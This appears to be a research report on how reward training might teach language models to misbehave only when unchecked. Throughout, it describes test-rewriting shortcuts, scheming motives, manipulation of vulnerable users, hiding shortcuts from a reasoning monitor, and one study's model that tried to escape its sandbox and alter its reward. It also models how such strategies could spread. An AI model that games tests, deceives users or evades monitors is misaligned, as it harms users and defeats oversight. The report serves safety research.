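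Language model training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, this division makes that success count about three times as much. But a success must first be sampled, so the wait for a rare strategy still grows in proportion to 1/π₀.

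Many training procedures also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, a strategy's starting probability affects its final probability as well as how long training takes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that each strategy's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. With A = 0.5 and a penalty strength of 0.05, the odds of the conditional strategy rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A strategy that starts at 10⁻³ therefore ends at about 96%, while one that starts at 10⁻⁶ ends at about 2%, however long training lasts.

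### When the strategy never turns up

These formulas average over every episode the agent might play, but a real run samples only some of them. The chance that M episodes never contain the strategy is (1 − π₀)^M. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained small models on 12,800 sampled responses per run. In such a run, a strategy with a probability of 10⁻³ would appear about 13 times. A strategy with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would have a 98.7% chance of never appearing, in which case its advantage would make no difference. Schaper and Louis's formula for the waiting time for a new trait does not include fitness for the same reason.

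*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward function evaluates. If a developer made the conditional strategy a hundred times rarer before reward training, plain policy gradient would take a hundred times longer to amplify it, and might never sample it. Replicator-like updates would need only about 9 more units of time.

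Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the starting model lacks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes studies on both sides. Some find that reward training helps a model sample good answers more efficiently but does not extend what it can do. Others find that long training with periodic resets produces strategies absent from the base model. Part of the disagreement may be about what "absent" means. A strategy that never appears in a few hundred samples could easily have a probability of one in 10,000, and a long training run would still sample it.

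A strategy is often rare because it requires several unusual choices at once. Suppose the repair agent checks the directory for a file about reviewers in one episode in 100, and rewrites the tests one time in ten when it finds that nobody is reviewing. It then does both in about 10⁻³ of unchecked episodes. If reading the directory also helps with honest repairs, training will make that habit common, and the combination could become up to a hundred times more frequent. If it wastes effort, training makes both the habit and the combination rarer. So the intermediate forms matter again whenever the complete strategy is too rare to appear by itself.

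The starting frequency doesn't fully predict the result of training, either. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares models prepared in different ways before reward training. Two of them had the same 92.68% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, but after the same kind of training, one finished 1.85 points ahead of the other. How a model spreads its probability over possible continuations apparently matters too.

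### The Price equation

Growth is easy to calculate for a mixture of two strategies. But a language model produces a wide variety of responses, and a trait such as looking for signs of a test may appear in many of them, both good and bad. For such cases, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer's paper uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

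Give every pair of prompt and response a trait score, s. For a yes-or-no trait, the score is 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that pair. If the average trait level is T, its change over the step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term is the covariance between reinforcement and the trait. It is positive if the responses that training makes more likely tend to have higher trait scores. If the conditional strategy makes up one response in 1,000 and a step raises its probability by 10%, the covariance is 0.0001, which equals the increase in the strategy's frequency. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same response. In biology, it arises when offspring differ from their parents. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally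 flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait inside the model, because training can change how the model represents the trait.

A trait can spread in this way even when the reward doesn't depend on it, if it tends to occur in well-rewarded responses. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They first demonstrated it with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but the frequency of a trait that no action had could not change.

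Measuring behavioural divergence takes one more step, because no single response can reveal it. An agent that rewrites the tests in an unchecked episode may be test-conditional, or it may rewrite them everywhere. Tracking the trait requires calculating the covariance separately for episodes where the detector outputs "test" and episodes where it outputs "no test", then taking the difference. Soubki and colleagues' main experiment used a similar method, with hints in place of tests.

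### Learning to follow every hint

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic problems with four answer choices. Each prompt also said that another person had suggested one of the answers, except in a control condition without suggestions. In the other conditions, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses to each.

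Soubki and colleagues measured how much the model followed hints by giving it 512 further questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They took how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested a different one. The score would be 0 for a model that ignored hints and 1 for a model that always followed them.

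Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimates, summed over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The Price equation is an identity, so the two must agree if the measurements are good. It accounts for the change between two existing versions of a model, and Soubki and colleagues say that it doesn't predict where training will go.

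The models settled on following every hint, which is a uniform rule. A conditional rule could have scored better. Suppose a model can solve a fifth of the problems, knows which ones they are, and guesses the rest. If the hints are right half the time, the scores would be as follows.

| Rule | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Ignore the hint | 40% |
| Always follow the hint | 50% |
| Follow it only when unable to solve the problem | 60% |

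If the hints are right 90% of the time, the conditional rule beats always following them by only 2 points, so training would favour it only weakly. All of this assumes that the model can judge the hints, and the experiment doesn't show that such a small model could. It may have lacked that ability, or it may have had it but seldom used it, while agreeing with the hint was common from the start and was rewarded immediately.

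Hints that were right only 10% of the time also carried information. A model that could do no arithmetic would have scored 30% by avoiding the suggested answer and guessing among the other three, compared with 25% by ignoring the hint. The models apparently didn't learn to do this within 100 updates. The 5-point advantage is small, and a model might rarely try this rule.

### How a test detector could hitchhike

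In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 internal features as traits. Five were more active in correct answers, five were less active, and five were unrelated to correctness. They trained only the layers after the measured layer, so a given response's feature scores stayed fixed and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, with most of the change in the first three to five steps. The unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. Price estimates of the change at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes.

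The same mechanism could build a test detector before the agent has any use for it. If responses in which the repair agent reads its surroundings carefully also tend to fix the program, training will reinforce careful reading, and the agent will also get better at noticing a reviewer's file. Its reward rises throughout, although none of the increase comes from telling checked episodes from unchecked ones. In the reward model, the route in which detection improves first and behaviour diverges later had a plateau, but with hitchhiking, reward would rise there.

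### What the starting mixture decides

In Geodesic's first toy model of competing strategies, two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less. Whichever of the two good actions starts out more likely gets sampled more, so it gets larger updates and pulls further ahead. If the two start out equally likely, chance determines which one pulls ahead. In simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same start ended with quite different mixtures of actions.

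The second model has a faithful way of doing a task, which works 80% of the time, and a hack, which always works. If both start equally likely, the agent learns the hack. If the hack starts rare, the agent learns the faithful solution first and switches to the hack later. With the exact gradient this switch always happens eventually, but it can take a long time. Once the agent mostly works faithfully, the hack's advantage is 0.2. By the formula above, the hack then needs about 5,000 units of time to take over from a probability of 10⁻³, and about 5 million from 10⁻⁶. A low starting probability delays the hack less reliably when the sample is finite, because an early lucky success can start the feedback.

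A common strategy can overtake a better one in the same way. Suppose inspectors check a fifth of the repair agent's episodes, so the uniform shortcut scores 0.2 and a perfect conditional strategy scores 0.8. The agent mostly complies, but takes the uniform shortcut in 1% of episodes and follows the conditional strategy in 0.01%. Plain policy gradient at first reinforces the uniform shortcut 25 times as strongly as the conditional strategy, because the shortcut is a hundred times as common and has a quarter of the advantage. The shortcut takes over, and the conditional strategy then has to displace it, starting from a very low share. With replicator-like updates, the conditional strategy would overtake the shortcut after about 8 units of time, before either had become common.

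Geodesic's third model covers the case where every training episode is checked. In training, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking produce the same actions from different motives, and both complete the task. Only the aligned one completes it elsewhere. Because both earn the same reward in training, the one that starts with the larger share wins. Three runs with different starting shares looked identical throughout training but behaved differently outside it.

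*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* reports a similar effect in language models that researchers deliberately built as mixtures of policies. One model combined two policies, called Alice and Bob, that did well on differently tagged versions of the same questions. When the researchers rewarded correct answers on Bob's version, accuracy improved on that version and fell to 0% on Alice's. Training had selected the Bob policy, since the underlying questions were identical and the model can hardly have lost the ability to answer them.

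### One rule for many environments

So far, the conditional strategy has been a habit specific to one task. An agent could also follow a general rule, "do what is rewarded here", on every task. The blog post *Physics of RL* models how such reward-seeking might emerge. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, in many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly.

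In the model, every response either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. Three quantities change during training in each environment: how often the agent reasons about reward, how well it does when it reasons that way (its reward-seeking skill), and how well it does otherwise (its local skill, made up of habits that work in that environment). Each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. What the agent learns in one environment carries over to similar ones. The model leaves out any transfer between the two skills, which the post calls unrealistic.

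With a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking skill itself improves very quickly. Otherwise local habits catch up before the rare strategy has had time to grow. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it carries over between them and local skill doesn't. The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the relation is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same general pattern.

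A stripped-down version of the argument shows where the straight line could come from. Spread a fixed amount of training evenly over N environments, and suppose that local habits catch up after τ updates in each. The advantage of the general rule then lasts for Nτ updates in total. Every update strengthens the rule, whichever environment it comes from, so the rule needs about 1/(Aπ₀) of them. It wins if

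N > 1/(Aπ₀τ).

With A = 0.5 and τ = 100, the rule needs more than 20 environments if it starts at 10⁻³, and more than 20,000 if it starts at 10⁻⁶. In this version, variety keeps the alternatives weak for longer but doesn't speed up the rule's growth, so the run still has to be long enough for the rule to grow.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, addresses the same problem with a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several training pipelines and models, and they hope such measurements will let researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

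Transfer mostly determines how far the argument about variety applies to real training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the strategy probabilities on a new task don't change if that task doesn't overlap with the training tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes building small models in which researchers can set the relevant quantities and test the predictions. It doesn't claim to have measured transfer in a language model.

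### Can a general rule skip the half-built stage?

Suppose an agent has learned a general rule on other tasks, which is to work out what the grader wants and act on it, and now meets the repair task for the first time. Following this rule, it rewrites the tests unless it sees evidence of an inspector. The agent is test-conditional from its first episode, although no training step built a detector for this task or linked one to the shortcut. The general rule already contains the link, and the detector is the agent's ordinary ability to read a situation.

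The accuracy of that reading still matters. If the agent judges correctly 70% of the time and acts on every judgement, it scores −0.10 on the repair task, as before. This is less of an obstacle than it was for a task-specific habit, partly because gains on other tasks can outweigh the loss. If the rule gains 0.05 on each of nine other tasks and loses 0.10 on this one, it still gains 0.035 on average, and training continues to strengthen it. The gains elsewhere let the half-built conditional strategy cross its fitness valley on the repair task. Training could also add an exception for repair tasks, but the exception would raise the average score by only 0.01 and would also have to start from a low frequency.

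The other is that an agent reasoning about reward can take the penalty into account. If it knows that a caught shortcut loses three times what an unnoticed one gains, it will take the shortcut only when it is more than 75% sure that nobody is checking. This is the cautious threshold from the reward model, and using it removed the valley when evidence comes in degrees. Trial and error would have to tune a habit to this threshold, whereas a reward-seeker could work it out before its first attempt, if its beliefs about the penalty are right.

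Some evidence suggests that trained models can behave this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke an honesty promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. However, vigji (2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

Such a rule could also aim at something other than reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that a model might want to protect its goals from evaluators who could retrain it or withhold it from release. It could then look especially well behaved in tests without thinking about its training reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make a family of related motives plausible.

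### Would the extra reasoning last?

The main reply to this is that reasoning about reward may atrophy once the agent no longer needs it. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* wants the model to include the overhead of reward-seeking. If reward-seeking merely supplements local skill, the agent would do better to develop the local skill further than to maintain both. The commenter notes that the same objection can also favour reward-seeking, because one general skill may require less overhead than hundreds of local ones. The post sets aside penalties on long reasoning, the most obvious source of such overhead.

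A strategy can decline slowly for the same reason that it can grow slowly. Suppose local habits now earn as much reward as reasoning about it does, except that a length penalty makes the reasoning worse by 0.01. If the agent reasons this way in half of its episodes, plain policy gradient takes about 1,300 units of time to reduce that to a tenth of episodes. If it does so in 99.9% of them, the better alternative is itself a rare strategy, and getting down to half takes about 100,000 units, so training may well end first.

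The effect of training also depends on which part of the reasoning is unused. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible partly because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental steps. A model with a different goal, which reasons each time that earning reward will serve that goal, has an extra step that training could gradually remove. But as long as checked and unchecked episodes alternate unpredictably, the agent has to keep looking for signs of a check. Training might therefore remove only the thought about reward and leave a habit of rewriting the tests when no reviewer is present. The model would then no longer be a reward-seeker, but its behaviour would still be test-conditional.

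Geodesic raises a related possibility. A model may comply during training partly from an honest motive and partly from a scheming one. Because schemers sometimes defect, the scheming motive produces the rewarded action slightly less reliably, so training may gradually shift weight to the honest motive even if it starts out much weaker. With the repair agent's payoffs, this depends on how many episodes are checked. The honest motive averages 0, and a scheming motive that slips in 5% of checked episodes averages −0.15 in those episodes, so training favours honesty if inspectors check every episode. If they check half and the schemer takes the shortcut in all the rest, the scheming motive averages 0.425 per episode, and training favours it instead.

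## Has reward training produced context-dependent misbehaviour?

Reward training has produced context-dependent misbehaviour, at least with simulated users. In a 2024 experiment, chatbots trained on reward alone learned to manipulate some users while giving the rest sound advice. More recently, researchers have measured how a related trait, sensitivity to what a grader will reward, grew during the training of OpenAI's o3.

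How much such a result tells us about fitness valleys depends on how the behaviour arose. Researchers sometimes train a model directly on examples of conditional behaviour, which shows that the model can hold the strategy but not that reward alone would have produced it. If the behaviour did come from reward alone, any valley in that case was shallow enough for training to cross. Measurements from several points in training are more useful still, because they can show whether the model adopted a uniform strategy first and whether its reward fell before it rose.

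### Conditional behaviour that researchers installed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes a clear case of direct installation. To test a method for detecting whose wishes a model follows, the team needed models for which they already knew the answer. They built three from the open model gpt-oss-120b, one meant to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership.

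They put the original model in a workspace whose documents gave each party different preferences, and told it to act for one party. They kept only the runs in which its final action suited that party. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the edited runs.

A fitness valley can't block this kind of training, because the model improves by getting closer to the examples, regardless of how much reward a half-copied version would earn. The model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to the original model's lean towards the grader.

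This category also includes the language models described earlier, which researchers built as mixtures of policies. The Kimi K2.6 experiment, where compliance came to depend on monitoring, is a hybrid because researchers installed the motives and reward then strengthened the behaviour.

### Users who reward manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of conditional misbehaviour from reward alone. Its main starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

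In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. Most users rated good advice highly. The rest, whom the researchers called gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

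In this report's terms, conversations with gameable users were the unchecked episodes, because harmful replies gained reward there, and conversations with other users were the checked episodes, because the same replies lost reward. The detector was whatever the chatbot could infer from the notes.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a new set of users, and training then made replies like the best-rated sixteenth more likely and those like the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The researchers supplied no examples of manipulation, so it had to appear first through random variation in the chatbot's replies.

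When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When the researchers mixed gameable users with others, the chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users' harmful habits while still advising the others properly. This happened even when only 2% of users were gameable, with little sign of the effect weakening.

Williams and colleagues then varied the cue, with equal numbers of each kind of user.

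| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| A favourite colour in the notes (red, against blue for the others) | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, but clear differences in their messages | Also faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, and only subtle differences in their messages | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
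| Nothing at the start, only later replies | It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |

The colour experiment is the most useful for the question of small steps. Llama could presumably read colours from the start, but nothing about red suggests a liking for bad advice, so reward must have built that link. This matches the two-parameter policy described earlier, in which a reliable feature already exists and training only has to connect it to behaviour. The "gullible" notes may have slowed learning by making the chatbot more careful with those users at first, leaving fewer harmful replies to reinforce.

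In the experiment with identical openings, the chatbot had something closer to a half-built detector. It was 3.75 times as likely to behave harmfully with a gameable user as with another user. Suppose a harmful reply gained as much reward with a gameable user as it lost with any other. If the two groups were equal in size, K would be 1, and the ratio of 3.75 would be well above that threshold. If only 2% of users were gameable, K would be 49, and acting on the detector would lose reward. The break-even share is about 21%. Williams and colleagues also expected the rates of harmful behaviour to depend on how common gameable users were, because an uncertain chatbot has to weigh both possibilities.

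The researchers trained each model until its reward stopped rising and tracked its behaviour from round to round. They report that reward increased over training, and they report no drop before the model reached the conditional strategy. But they wanted to know whether manipulation would emerge, not how it developed, and an average over a whole round could hide a brief dip.

The route probably had no valley, because the notes made the detector nearly perfect from the start and a single reply could contain the complete harmful behaviour. The selection rule may also have helped. If gameable users gave some of the most extreme ratings, their conversations would have made up much more than 2% of the data selected for training.

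### Adding safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety-training data into every round, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting, but the models did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

This is arguably the study's closest parallel to test-conditional behaviour. The models earned reward for behaving well on prompts from the safety data and for behaving harmfully with gameable users, and they learned to do both. They didn't need a concept of being tested, because the two kinds of prompt looked different and the safety tests presumably looked more like the safety data than like therapy conversations.

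In the second attempt, another language model judged each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. One version also used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The judge made mistakes, so by this report's definition it checked only some episodes. The results varied between settings. In one, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without the judge, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the judge was added, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which the judge often missed.

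The chatbot had replaced one shortcut with another that the judge was less likely to catch. It could use the new shortcut in every conversation, and had not learned to recognise when the judge would catch it. The choice between two uniform strategies and a conditional one leaves out this possibility. A less detectable shortcut may be easier to reach than a test detector, since the model only has to change what it does, not judge when to do it.

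### Cheating where a grader is visible

In 2026 Anthropic studied what happens when flawed training tasks reward cheating. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the company trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 environments that had previously allowed some form of cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack infrastructure and change its own reward function. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

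Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus when a request had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

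The model misbehaved when it saw a grader and behaved well otherwise, which reverses the usual test-conditional pattern. In its training, a visible grader had meant that cheating would earn points. The grader did not catch the cheating, so the graded tasks were unchecked in this report's sense.

The result also suggests that conditional behaviour can arise without any reward for being conditional. The training rewarded cheating on graded tasks, and the model's conduct elsewhere stayed much as it was. Every increase in cheating could raise reward, and behaving well in ordinary conversation did not lower it, so training did not have to cross a fitness valley. However, these accounts compare the model before and after training and include no scores from the stages in between.

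Training a model in one narrow kind of misconduct can also make it misbehave elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten contrasts Hacker Opus with a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. That model then misbehaved in many unrelated ways, such as recommending theft to people who wanted money. Hacker Opus was also trained in a narrow kind of misconduct, but its ordinary behaviour stayed largely intact.

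### Four checkpoints of one training run

Højmark and colleagues tracked how grader-following developed during a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. At four checkpoints, from early to late in the run, they measured how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been a poor test, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model followed the grader, its two copies would behave differently, each matching the grader's preference in its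 own documents. If it ignored both parties, the copies would behave the same way.

The first tests concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader in turn against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over each of the three as training went on. When the documents set the other parties against one another, the results changed comparatively little over training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two other sets of tasks, including one of realistic agentic programming.

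The next experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

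These figures can be converted into the two parameters of the earlier policy, θ for the general tendency to take the shortcut and w for how much behaviour depends on the cue. Between the two checkpoints, θ rises from about −0.8 to −0.2 and w from about 0.4 to 2.1. So the model's overall tendency to break the promise changed much less than its dependence on the grader's apparent preference. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

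The cue in this experiment was a belief that applied to a whole copy of the model, so it did not distinguish one episode from another. The researchers suggest that a model of this kind might keep its promises only because it infers that honesty is being graded. If so, it would become test-conditional as soon as it noticed that only some episodes were graded for honesty. The researchers didn't train or test the model on such a mixture.

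The rewards came from o3's ordinary training and were not designed to favour grader-following in one situation and penalise it in another. The upward trend suggests that the trait developed gradually, but the trend is in the model's sensitivity to the grader, not in its reward, and four checkpoints from one run could easily miss a dip. Grader-following may have spread because it earned reward itself or because it tended to accompany something else that did. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help to distinguish these explanations.

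Two models supplied by Redwood Research allow a cleaner comparison of behaviour before and after training. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the automatic tests. Both learned to edit the test files, the same shortcut as the repair agent's. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the models' programming style depended on the grader's supposed preference. On one style choice, the average effect of that preference rose after training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

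None of Redwood's training was designed to make the models sensitive to the grader's taste in programming style, but training that rewarded a shortcut produced or strengthened a more general habit of following the grader. As the previous section suggested, such a habit could become conditional in other tasks without separate training.

Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, which come closest to measuring whether a partly developed detector increases reward. Probes of the model's activations showed that it represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. This distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic pushed the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore already helping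 the model earn reward at that stage, so selection would have favoured keeping it. The findings don't show how the representation first formed, or whether it increased reward when it was weaker.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

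During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visibility into the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline.

The 61% figure measures vocabulary, so it overstates the drop in shortcuts that the model discussed openly. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that suggest them did, then the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number it took silently roughly quadrupled.

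The model improved only where the penalty applied, which resembles test-conditional behaviour, but the penalised reasoning and the rewarded solution belonged to the same episode. The model didn't have to distinguish checked episodes from unchecked ones, because it could take the shortcut in every episode without mentioning it. Training can reach this uniform strategy in small steps, since each omitted mention avoids some of the penalty while the shortcut still earns its reward. A test of the repair agent's problem would have to penalise the shortcut itself in only some episodes and give the model a way to recognise those episodes.

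In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report, thezvi notes that Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

### Runs that ended in uniform behaviour

In several experiments described earlier, models could have behaved conditionally but settled on one rule for every case. Examples are the experiment with arithmetic hints and, for most model families, the one with allies and rivals.

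Anthropic found another case in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. Xataka reports that the model began writing comments for a presumed reviewer, even in tasks that were not meant to have one. It also exploited a reward for honesty by piling up caveats, which raised its score. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. The model had learned what reviewers reward, but it wrote for them even when there were none. If unread comments barely lowered its score, training put little pressure on it to write them only when there was a reviewer.

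As the previous section described, a common strategy can crowd out a better one that starts out rarer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simple policy, an output with mediocre reward can delay training in this way for arbitrarily long. Giving that output less than its true reward can then speed up learning, because the policy no longer shifts towards it.

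In the experiment with allies and rivals, the revised rewards made indiscriminate deception less attractive, which may have helped the model learn the conditional strategy in the same way. The comparison is loose, since the theory covers a single prompt and the revision changed other payoffs too. Still, it suggests that training can fail to reach a conditional strategy because it settles on a uniform one that scores well enough, even if no partly learned version of the conditional strategy scores worse.

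This complicates the lesson from Avida, where rewards for simple functions helped organisms evolve a complex one. An organism could keep a simple function while it acquired the next, but complete strategies compete for the same probability, so rewarding an inferior one can delay learning the best one. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hurt in practice too, when a model is much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

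OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* gives an example of broad improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received only the usual reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Only three evaluations showed a statistically significant decline.

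In a separate run, the added conversations concerned only health, yet the model also cheated less on coding tasks and did better on tests of deception. So good conduct rewarded in one setting can spread to others, just as bad conduct did after the training on insecure code.

These runs provide little evidence about whether training would avoid a conditional strategy that earned more reward. The added conversations rewarded good behaviour throughout and did not deliberately contrast checked and unchecked episodes. The 53 evaluations are also tests, so a model that behaved well only when tested could have achieved the same scores.
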